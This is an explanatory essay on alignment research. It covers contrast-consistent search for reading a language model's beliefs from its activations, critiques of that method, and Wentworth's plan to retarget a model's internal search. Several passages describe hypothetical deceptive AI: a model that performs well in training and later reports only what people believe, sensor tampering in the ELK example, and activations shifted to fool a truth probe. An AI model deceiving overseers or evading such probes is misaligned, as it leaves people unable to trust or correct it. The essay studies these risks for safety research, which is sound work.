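# Burns's "Discovering Latent Knowledge" and Wentworth's "Retarget the Search" as parts of an alignment plan

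## How contrast-consistent search looks for truth inside a language model

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the numbers inside a language model, rather than the text it writes, to work out which answers the model treats as true. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt introduced it in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. That month, Burns also wrote a companion post for the forum LessWrong on how such a method might fit into a plan for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The paper was presented as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023.

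John Wentworth's "Retarget the Search" is a separate proposal, published in August 2022, four months before the CCS paper. The idea is to find the process inside a model that searches for ways to reach a goal, then point that process at a goal people choose. Burns's post does not mention Wentworth's proposal. Both proposals depend on a model's internals containing something people can use that its outputs may not show.

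### Why human labels run out

Before a language model produces a word, each of its layers represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. One layer's list for a single position in the text may hold a thousand or several thousand numbers, and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to predict some property of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable. The weights define a direction in the space. If true and false statements separate along some direction, it is called a truth direction.

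Researchers usually train a probe on examples that people have labelled, which is impossible when people cannot supply the labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known statement of this problem. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage looks good. Some of those sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks equally good. The prediction model could hardly forecast the tampered footage correctly unless its calculations included the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to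 report what it knows in cases like this, where people cannot check the answer.

An obvious first attempt is to add a question-answering output to the model, train it on easy scenarios where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest on the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two different things this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts the model's own picture of the room into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as the answer. The two differ only when the footage fools people. They give identical answers on every correctly labelled training example, so training on these examples cannot select for the direct translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

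Burns and colleagues see the same difficulty in ordinary language models. A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to produce text people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Because these problems come from what training rewards rather than from a lack of ability, Burns and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will fix them. Their aim is more modest than that of Christiano and colleagues, who want a method that holds up in the worst case. Burns and colleagues study existing models empirically and look for an unsupervised method, meaning one that uses no human labels of which answers are correct. Burns thinks such a method could carry over to models that know more than people do, largely because it has no raters to fool. In 2025 Burns co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation* with Wen, Ankner and colleagues,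 which pursues the same goal with a different algorithm. *Unsupervised Elicitation* reports results competitive with training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions and of mathematics.

### The method step by step

CCS starts from a set of questions with two possible answers and turns each into a contrast pair by writing it twice, once with each answer. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is paired with "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, both versions might ask whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, with one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". One version in each pair is true and the other false, but CCS doesn't need labels showing which is which. The language model processes both versions, and CCS collects the activations at the last token (roughly, the last word or piece of a word) of each.

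The two halves of a pair differ in two ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. Only the second difference matters here, but the first is far easier to find. A probe that gave every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version a probability of 0 would meet both of the training conditions below perfectly while containing no information about any answer. To block this shortcut, CCS computes the average activations of all the "Yes" versions, $\mu^+$, and subtracts that average from each of them. It then treats the "No" versions the same way, with their own average $\mu^-$:

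$$\tilde{\phi}(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the raw activations on text $x$. After the subtraction, any weighted sum of activations has the same average over both groups, so a linear probe can no longer put all the "Yes" versions on one side and all the "No" versions on the other. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* also rescales the activations, but the method does not depend on this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes what the subtraction removes as "the most salient feature of the contrast pair differences". However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) say in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this normalization only partly removes the difference in endings.

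Next comes the probe, which turns activations into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

The vector $\theta$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $\theta$ and $b$ and leaves the language model alone. Write $p^+$ for the probe's output on the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for its output on the "No" version. A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to one, so the consistency loss penalizes any departure from that:

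$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2$$

On its own this term has a useless solution, since a probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies it exactly. The confidence loss therefore pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

This term would also be useless alone, because a probe could output 0 for everything. CCS adds the two terms and averages the sum over all the pairs. The trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which CCS averages into $\tilde{p} = \frac{1}{2}(p^+ + 1 - p^-)$. A value above 0.5 counts as one answer and a value below it as the other.

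Some invented pairs make the arithmetic concrete.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | $\tilde{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The pair 0.9 and 0.2 is slightly inconsistent (the two add up to 1.1) but fairly confident, and it scores much better than 0.5 for both. Roger (2023) showed in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the row with 0.4 twice is the best a probe can do if it ignores its input and always outputs the same number. The best constant is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because of a small flaw in the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this with a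 symmetric version of the term.

The last two rows give opposite answers to the same question but have identical losses. More generally, if a probe is perfectly consistent, reversing all its answers across a dataset leaves its loss unchanged. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group is true.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge* argues that the groups should relate to truth because few other features of a language model are likely to be consistent under negation in this way. This is the most contested step in the method. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) objects that one would expect the same consistency from any variable with two values.

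### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0), all small and old by present standards. The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one sentence implies another, the likelier ending of a story, yes-no questions about a passage, and everyday physical common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), using 60% for training and 40% for testing, and phrased each task in about nine ways. They trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, which can be chosen without labels.

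"Discovering Latent Knowledge" compares CCS with two other ways of getting answers. Zero-shot prompting asks the model the question directly and takes whichever answer the model gives a higher probability. Because models often favour one answer whatever the question, the paper also calibrates this baseline by shifting the threshold until half the predictions fall on each side. The other method is logistic regression, a supervised probe trained on the same activations with the correct labels, which the paper treats as a ceiling.

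| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The headline gain of 4% is four percentage points, from 67.2 for the calibrated baseline to 71.2 for CCS in the bottom row. "Discovering Latent Knowledge" reports a standard error of at most about 0.8 points, so sampling noise does not explain the gain. But the gain is very uneven across models, with T5 improving by 12.7 points and the other four models in the average improving by a mean of less than two. The average excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, which inflates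 its zero-shot score. That is a fair reason, but including T0 would shrink the average gain to 1.2 points. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and a linear probe trained with labels.

A model's accuracy often varies with the wording of a prompt, but it varied about half as much with CCS as with calibrated prompting. The standard deviation across wordings averaged 3.2 percentage points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

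None of this shows that CCS finds anything beyond the answers the model would have given anyway. To test that, Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, saying, for example, that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give a wrong answer to the real question, even if its activations encode the right one. On UnifiedQA, the prefix cut calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

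This experiment comes closest to testing what the method is for, but it provides weaker evidence than it first seems to. UnifiedQA was the only one of the six models whose answers got much worse. T5 lost 2.8 points, and GPT-J and RoBERTa improved, so the prefix did little to mislead the other five models and CCS had little to resist. "Discovering Latent Knowledge" also reports that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and acknowledges in a footnote that the prefix may hurt accuracy just because it is unlike the text the model usually sees. CCS was robust when applied to activations in UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input, but in the decoder, the part that writes the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers.

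A less publicized test in the appendix of "Discovering Latent Knowledge" shows more clearly that CCS can find information a model's outputs don't provide. The test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanked-out words, and moved the label ("positive" or "negative") from the end of the prompt to the middle, so there was no particular reason for the model's output at the final position to contain an answer. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for a version of zero-shot prompting adapted to the setting. However, this is only one dataset, and sentiment is easy to find in a language model.

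Probes also worked on tasks they were not trained on. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is evidence against the suspicion that CCS merely learns which label tends to be right in each dataset. It is weaker evidence for the loss function, since plain clustering of the same contrast pairs averaged 70.1%, and later critics attribute most of the performance to the pairs. Burns and his colleagues did not test outright deception because they knew of no suitable evaluation.

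### Choosing which end means "true"

The loss does not determine which of the two groups contains the true statements, so somebody has to decide, and all of these accuracies depend on that decision. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways against the test set's correct answers and kept the higher figure. They disclose this in one sentence and say they did it for simplicity.

The practice means that no CCS probe can score below 50%. A probe that gets 30% of the answers right is scored as if it got 70% right. The zero-shot baseline was not scored this way, so the comparison favours CCS. The advantage would be small if probes guessed at random, since the better of a random guesser's two scores on 400 test questions averages about 52%. But many directions in activation space correlate somewhat with the right answer, positively or negatively, and the rule counts every negative correlation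 as a positive one.

Roger measured the effect by scoring untrained probes with random weights. On some of the easier datasets they averaged 75%. Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than with the 50% expected from guessing, and that by this standard it does better "but not by a huge margin". In a comment under Roger's post, a CCS co-author disagreed about the margin, pointing out that going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth. The co-author also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points seem fair. Roger had kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%, where a random direction has the best chance of picking up something useful.

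The paper's abstract describes the method as "purely unsupervised". That is true of the training, but each reported accuracy uses one bit of information from the test labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". This is only one bit, and for questions that people can answer, a handful of labelled examples would be enough to determine it. But CCS is meant for questions that nobody can answer, which have no test labels. One could choose the end using easy questions and assume that it keeps its meaning on hard ones, but that requires the same kind of generalization from easy to hard that makes ELK difficult.

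In an appendix, Burns and colleagues sketch a way to identify which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Negation can't distinguish true from false because it treats them symmetrically, but "and" treats them differently. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. One of the two statements must be false, so the compound "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" is false too, and the group in which the probe places it is the false group. If the statements are joined with "or" instead, the compound is true, and its group is the true group. This method needs no labels, but the model has to represent the truth of compound statements as well as simple ones. Burns and colleagues offered it as possible in principle and did not use it for their results. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop poster by Bashkansky, Loughridge and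 Tang, later used the logic of conjunctions to make CCS "fully unsupervised".

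## Burns's argument that the method can scale to superhuman models

CCS would matter most for models that contain knowledge people lack, but Burns and colleagues could test it only on questions with known answers. In the companion post on how the paper "Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme", Burns (2022) argues that the approach has a good chance of working on far more capable models too. The post is a sketch, and Burns expects some of its hypotheses to be wrong. Several of the best objections are in the comments, and Burns replies to some of them.

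Burns considers "GPT-n", an imagined descendant of GPT-3 that still learns by predicting text. If GPT-n learned to predict news articles from their dates, and became good at predicting future articles, it would have a better picture of the world than any person, but nobody knows how to recover that picture, even in principle. Burns thinks that making such a model honest captures much or most of the difficulty of making AI honest in general, and would be fairly optimistic about alignment if that problem were solved.

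### What the argument leaves out

Burns acknowledges that the CCS experiments do not show that a future model will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer, or that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense. They also do not show that anyone can separate a model's beliefs from its representation of what a person would say, and they recovered no superhuman knowledge.

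The argument also assumes that GPT-n does not try to hide its representations. One commenter described a model that understands it is in training, performs well there, and later computes only what a person would believe. Excluding this case by assumption is a sensible way to make the research problem tractable, but it means the argument doesn't cover the models for which a lie detector would be most valuable.

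Even with that assumption, Burns has three worries:

- CCS may be too unreliable.
- GPT-n may never work out whether a given sentence is true.
- CCS may find "what a human would say" instead of what GPT-n believes.

Burns regards unreliability as an engineering problem with plenty of easy improvements left, and spends most of the argument on the other two.

### Evidence from questions people can answer

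Burns expects alignment methods that rely on human feedback to stop working once models become more capable than their raters, so the success of these methods today is weak evidence about later models. Training a CCS probe doesn't depend on whether a person could answer the questions, so Burns takes its success on human-level questions as some evidence that it will work on harder ones. Burns uses "unsupervised" strictly. Reading off a raw language model's answers also requires no labels, but Burns doesn't count it as unsupervised, because such a model predicts what people would write, including their mistakes.

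Burns also points out a weakness in this step. Current models may represent roughly what a human would say is true and nothing beyond that. If so, CCS has succeeded so far by finding the feature it would need to avoid in GPT-n. Those successes would still show that a search without labels can find a truth-like feature (one that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation), but not that it can find the right one in GPT-n.

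In a long comment, a researcher who was also working on ELK questioned whether leaving out labels helps much. The researcher argued that if a model represents truth along a single direction, "answer honestly" is a much simpler rule than the cheating strategies that Christiano and colleagues describe, so a supervised probe that favours simple rules should find it too. If the model represents truth in some complicated way, most unsupervised methods will miss it as well. The researcher still thought unsupervised methods were useful as a check, because although adding labels can only improve a method's chances, a method that needs them to perform well has probably overfitted.

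Burns agreed that unsupervised methods were mostly helpful for validation, but replied that they need not rely on simplicity alone. The broader aim is to combine enough properties of truth that only one feature has them all, and Burns doubted that human oversight would help much with that. This argument supports a future method better than the published one, CCS, which checks only that answers are confident and consistent under negation.

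The commenter was also less impressed by the accuracies. A model that gives an answer presumably has a clean internal feature close to that answer, so a probe should be able to match zero-shot prompting, and the important measure is how far it exceeds it. The commenter estimated that CCS covered about half the gap between zero-shot prompting and the supervised probe (the averages in the CCS paper give 40%). This would look like a negative result if the supervised probe simply read off the model's honest answers. But the supervised probe probably also learns the task from its labels, so part of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with truth. Burns had found it surprising that a probe could match zero-shot prompting without any labels, and agreed that the results provide little evidence about how future models will represent truth.

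### Whether a superhuman model would represent truth

GPT-n could contain a great deal of knowledge and still not represent whether the sentence it is given is true. Burns gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level. Any concepts it has about these games are unconnected to language, so it would have no representation of the truth of English sentences for a probe to detect.

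Burns answers with a thought experiment in which we have the correct answers to some very hard questions that GPT-n can answer and people can't. If a prompt contains these questions and answers, followed by a new question of the same kind, a sufficiently good predictor of text should continue with a correct answer, because the earlier answers were correct. To do so, it has to represent whether the text is true, much as current models represent whether a review is favourable because that helps them predict what comes next.

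Nobody could write this prompt, because it requires answers that people lack. Burns's argument only requires that GPT-n would respond this way if given the prompt, but that leaves open what GPT-n represents under an ordinary prompt. Burns suggests a prompt that people could write, suggesting to GPT-n that its text may come from a truthful superhuman speaker. GPT-n would then predict better if it worked out what that speaker would say. Burns adds that it should be much easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to get it to say whether it is, and a probe only needs the model to consider it.

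The ELK researcher agreed that GPT-n would continue the prompt correctly but did not think this settled the matter. GPT-n might represent truth in a form that is hard to decode. "Report the truth" could then be a more complicated rule than "use what you know to give the answer that minimizes the loss", and training would favour the simpler rule. The researcher worried most about models that never learned from large amounts of true text, such as Go programs. Even so, the researcher thought Burns's hypothesis was more likely than not to hold, at least for some time after models pass human level.

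Burns put the probability of the hypothesis at 75–80%. Most of that came from a qualification that the hypothesis also holds if people can easily modify GPT-n to represent truth, through prompting or a change in training. That leaves less than 40% for GPT-n representing truth without modification, so the two positions are closer than they seem in the exchange.

Another commenter suggested that GPT-n might only track what generally accurate authors would write. A feature that tracks this would give correct answers to many new questions but repeat any error those authors share. Burns thought the commenter was probably right by default in many settings, but pointed to the thought experiment as a case where tracking the truth itself would improve the model's predictions.

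### How many truth-like features there are

If GPT-n represents its own beliefs, it will presumably also represent what people would say, because it still predicts human text. Both representations would be truth-like features, so CCS might find either.

Burns hopes that GPT-n has only a few features that CCS could mistake for its beliefs. On a random question, it may help GPT-n to compute whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so, but it will rarely help to compute what Bill Gates would think. A modified CCS could then list the candidates by finding one feature, looking for another with a low loss that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If GPT-n's beliefs are on the list, a few bits of information will be enough to identify them. Burns guesses one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thinks that even ten bits, for 1,024 candidates,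 "probably isn't very different".

The listing procedure would have to run on questions where truth and human opinion differ. They agree on most questions that people can answer, so on those questions a search for something uncorrelated with human opinion would tend to lead away from truth.

A commenter argued that the number of candidates could be astronomically large. For example, a model with three-dimensional activations might store three unrelated facts as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and represent the negation of a fact by flipping the sign, so that the negation of the first is (−1, 0, 0). Any direction whose three entries are each 1 or −1 then gives a weighted sum of 1 for one statement in every contrast pair and −1 for the other. Scaling up the weights brings the probe's probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 and 0, and the CCS loss arbitrarily close to zero.

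| Direction | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | true | true | true |
| (1, 1, −1) | true | true | false |
| (1, −1, 1) | true | false | true |
| (−1, 1, 1) | false | true | true |

Reversing these four directions gives four more, making 2³ = 8, one for each way to label three facts true or false. If the three facts are the "Yes" versions of their pairs, subtracting the averages removes only (1, 1, 1) and its reverse. In *d* dimensions there are 2^*d* such directions, so choosing one takes *d* bits. For a model with a thousand dimensions, that is a thousand bits instead of Burns's one to ten.

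The commenter did not think that real models store facts this way, but expected something similar with groups of facts, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans don't. If truth became useful late in training, the model could represent it by combining the groups it already had with the right signs, without building anything new. A few hundred independent groups would give 2 to the power of a few hundred truth-like features.

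Another commenter replied that this is impossible, since a network cannot contain more features than its parameters can encode. That commenter estimated that the number of features grows at most roughly as *d*² log *d*, where *d* is the network's width. The two commenters were using the word "feature" differently. The one who replied meant the distinct things that a model computes, while the one who raised the objection meant directions with a low CCS loss. Burns's guess about Bill Gates also concerns what the model computes, and it may well be right. But CCS searches over directions and does not distinguish those that the model computes or uses from the rest. The commenter who raised the objection thought that adding a condition to make this distinction might improve CCS, but didn't know what the condition would be. Farquhar and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion without assuming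 any particular geometry, by proving that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss.

Even on the narrower meaning of "feature", there may be too many features. In a post accompanying their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that a superintelligent agent would simulate many other agents, including other superintelligent ones, and would represent their knowledge similarly to its own. A misaligned agent might have a very good model of an aligned one. It might also model a near-copy of itself that is wrong about only one proposition, because imagining being wrong is useful for reasoning. Some of these features might appear only under particular prompts, but the model's own knowledge might not appear under every prompt either.

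They acknowledge that they have no solid evidence for this. When they looked for cases in which CCS had clearly found the mistaken beliefs of a simulated political group, they mostly got inconsistent and inaccurate probes. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* suggests that a model's own knowledge may give a stronger signal than other truth-like features, but says an experiment is needed to confirm this. Farquhar and colleagues are more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with alignment, and 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency methods in general.

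### Picking out the model's beliefs without labels

If the list is short and contains GPT-n's beliefs, someone still has to identify them, and Burns thinks this is possible without labels. In the simplest case there are two candidates, "what a human would say" and "what GPT-n believes". The test, which Burns credits to Beth Barnes, is to try both on questions so hard that people have no opinion. The feature for what a human would say should come out near 50%, while GPT-n's beliefs should be confidently true or false. A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, for example when someone has deceived them. Burns replied that the tester can choose questions where people clearly have no view, and the commenter conceded that this might work.

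The test works only if the other candidate is human, because a simulated superhuman agent would be confident on the same questions. It also requires a probe's confidence to fall when there is no knowledge behind it, and recent results are discouraging. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims that have no factual answer, and looked for methods that gave the political claims middling scores. The methods they tested, which included CCS, were often at least as confident about politics as about mathematics. The mixture was artificial, and some methods learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. People also have many opinions about politics, so this was not the test that Burns proposed. But the results show that a probe's confidence doesn't necessarily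 reflect something the model knows.

Burns considers a harder case in which GPT-n also represents what a misaligned AI would say. The tester has both features in this case but doesn't know which is which. The simulated AI lies exactly when the two disagree. Burns hypothesizes that lying has to be deliberate, so the simulation must keep track of when it lies. The disagreements should then be easier to predict from the representations behind the liar's answers than from those behind the honest ones, and the tester can measure this. Burns expects that the simulated liar would not adapt to defeat the test, because GPT-n would have the feature for reasons unrelated to the test. However, the test relies on there being lies to detect, and the near-copy that Farquhar and colleagues imagine would have none because it is only mistaken.

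Another proposal in the comments is to check more rules of logic. For example, a feature that marks both "P" and "if P then Q" as true should also mark "Q" as true. More intelligent systems are presumably more consistent, so a superhuman model's beliefs should pass more of these checks than its representation of human opinion does. They might even pass more than its representation of another clever AI's beliefs, because keeping an imaginary world free of contradictions takes work that the model may not do.

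In January 2023, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, a group of four in a research programme under John Wentworth, developed this idea in *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*. For two statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "cats are mammals", exactly one of the four combinations of truth and falsehood holds, so a probe's probabilities should satisfy

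$$p(P \wedge Q) + p(P \wedge \neg Q) + p(\neg P \wedge Q) + p(\neg P \wedge \neg Q) = 1$$

A probe that always outputs 0.5 fails, because its four values add up to 2 instead of 1. The group hoped that this constraint would let them drop the confidence loss and find probabilities that express real uncertainty, for example about a coin toss. A probe could still pass by giving every simple statement 0.5 and every compound one 0.25. A commenter on their proposal worried that current models might handle "and" and "or" too poorly for a linear probe to use them.

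Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligent model would be very consistent. Computing coherent probabilities over many related propositions is at least NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. They also suspect that a dangerously capable system is easier to build than a mostly coherent one. If they are right, the most consistent feature in GPT-n may not be its beliefs.

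The commenter who raised the counting problem proposed a way to avoid choosing which candidate feature is the truth. A system could reject any action that at least one consistent feature separates from obviously good actions. If GPT-n's beliefs are among the features, the system would reject every action that is bad according to those beliefs, along with some good actions that only look bad to people. But when there are 2^*d* consistent directions, the system will reject almost any action, because at least one direction will separate it from the obviously good ones. The commenter recognized that the scheme needs a condition that excludes the uninteresting directions, which nobody had been able to state.

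### What happens under optimization

CCS relies on convenient facts about how neural networks happen to represent things, such as truth lying along a direction. One commenter objected that such a method probably isn't robust enough to optimize against. A model trained to score well on a truth probe could raise its score by learning to say true things, or by learning to shift its activations along the probe's direction whatever it says. The commenter considered this a more serious problem than an AI manipulating its own thoughts to fool the probe, but thought a fragile method could still be a useful test of other techniques if nobody optimized against it too hard.

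Burns agreed that the proposal as stated would not withstand this, but argued that the easier problem is still worth solving because it contains much of the difficulty of the full problem. A solution might provide something like an aligned superintelligent oracle, which people could question without training it on the probe's outputs. Burns also had ideas for a more robust version, but had thought much less about them.

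Even a probe left out of training comes under selection pressure when it is used to choose plans. Asking an oracle about a single plan applies very little pressure, but choosing the best-scoring plan out of a million applies about 20 bits of selection, some of which favours plans that the probe gets wrong. In Christiano and colleagues' diamond vault example, the system finds plans that tamper with the camera through this kind of search.

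## Wentworth's plan to retarget a model's internal search

Burns's plan reads out what a model believes without changing any goals it may have, whereas John Wentworth's plan is to replace those goals. Wentworth set out his plan in August 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers often describe a complicated training scheme and then add that it would work better with good interpretability tools (tools for working out what a network's internal numbers represent). Wentworth argues that with good enough tools, people could align a system directly, without the scheme.

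### Two assumptions and three steps

The plan first assumes some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds in the same environment come to use roughly the same concepts. Wentworth's standard example, repeated in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so even a superintelligent observer soon loses track of them. After that, the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume summarize everything that helps predict the gas's motion, so any mind that studies gases has a reason to use those quantities. If something similar holds for "what the user intends", a model may have a concept of it that people could recognize.

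The second assumption is that the model develops a retargetable search, an internal problem-solving process that can be pointed at different goals. Wentworth takes the argument for this from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Training searches through possible networks for one that performs well, and the network it finds may itself search through possible plans for one that scores well on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and a network that does this a mesa-optimizer.

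Given both assumptions, the plan has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for the chosen target, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Point the search at the concept, by rewiring it or setting its input.

Suppose training has produced a system that searches for plans its supervisors will rate highly. Someone with the right tools would find where the search uses "high ratings" as its goal and replace that with the system's own concept of the user's intentions. The system would then search, as capably as before, for plans that carry out those intentions.

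### What the plan removes and what it leaves

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than another that produced the same behaviour in training. A system trained for high ratings has an outer alignment problem if flattering lies get high ratings. It would have an inner alignment problem if the ratings were perfect but the system had learned to pursue something else that usually accompanied high ratings.

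Wentworth says that retargeting "completely and totally eliminates" the inner alignment problem, because people set the internal objective themselves. Wentworth considers this the plan's main attraction, because other proposals tend to move the hard part of alignment around without removing any of it. The outer alignment problem remains, since someone still has to choose the target.

The claim holds only if the first two steps succeed. The interpretability tools might pick out a concept that resembles the user's intentions but differs in unusual cases, or a search that controls only some of the system's behaviour. In either case, the system would pursue something other than the chosen target, so a mistake in interpretability would bring back the inner alignment problem.

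Wentworth acknowledges several weaknesses in the plan. The model may have no single concept that matches the target, so the first step would probably be to write the target in the model's internal language. People would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system doesn't appear first. Nobody knows which targets a model can express, though Wentworth guesses that "user intention" is more likely to be expressible than "human values". Most seriously, he doesn't think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over". The ideal target would limit the harm from such an error, for example by leaving the system corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it.

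Either assumption could also be false. Wentworth replies that this would also weaken many rival proposals, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second reply depends on whether dangerous intelligence requires such a search, the main subject of the debate that followed.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, called the plan an interesting baseline but preferred the complicated schemes, for two reasons given in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. First, the complicated schemes don't need the model to contain a retargetable search, which Shah thinks the systems that matter probably won't have. Second, they get some benefit from weak interpretability tools, while retargeting gets none. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and even crude tools might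 let one of them show that the other is thinking about making pathogens. Wentworth agreed that these were the relevant disagreements, and the rest of their exchange was about the first.

Shah's case against learned search is partly about how much computation search takes. A model limited to 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on how it came up with those plans, and changing the rule for choosing among them may not help much. Training rewards efficiency, so Shah expects it to favour specialized heuristics (rules of thumb) over search.

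Wentworth answered that search need not mean generating complete plans and testing them. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding routes, always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled to reach point $n$ and $h(n)$ is a heuristic estimate of the distance still to go. Shah objected that anyone who retargets such a search has to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and that good heuristics are very specific to a goal. But a program can generate heuristics automatically by ignoring some of a problem's constraints, a technique called relaxation. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit can serve as $h(n)$. If the exit moves, the same rule supplies a new estimate. Wentworth expects most heuristics to depend on the environment and much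 less on the goal. Somebody with little free time does well to find a gap in the calendar first, whether the plan is a trip to the shops or a holiday.

Later that month, Wentworth developed the argument in *What's General-Purpose Search*, which defines such a search as a process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a good plan for achieving it. He argues that training should favour general-purpose search for two reasons. First, training tends to find compact solutions, because a solution that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary and so occupies more of the space that training explores. One general search is more compact than many specialized routines. Second, search is recursive. When planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to plan a route to San Francisco first, and a process that accepts any destination can do both. *Gradient descent doesn't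 select for inner search*, also from August 2022, disputes the first reason. Evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a small genome, but present networks have far more parameters than they need, so the pressure towards compactness may be weak.

Recursion also made it unclear what exactly people would retarget. If a system calls its search with a new subgoal every few moments, the part that matters is whatever chooses the subgoals. Wentworth proposed retargeting only the "outermost call", the one that the subgoals serve, and letting the system keep setting its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could be structured this way and saw no strong reason for the plan to fail if it were, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

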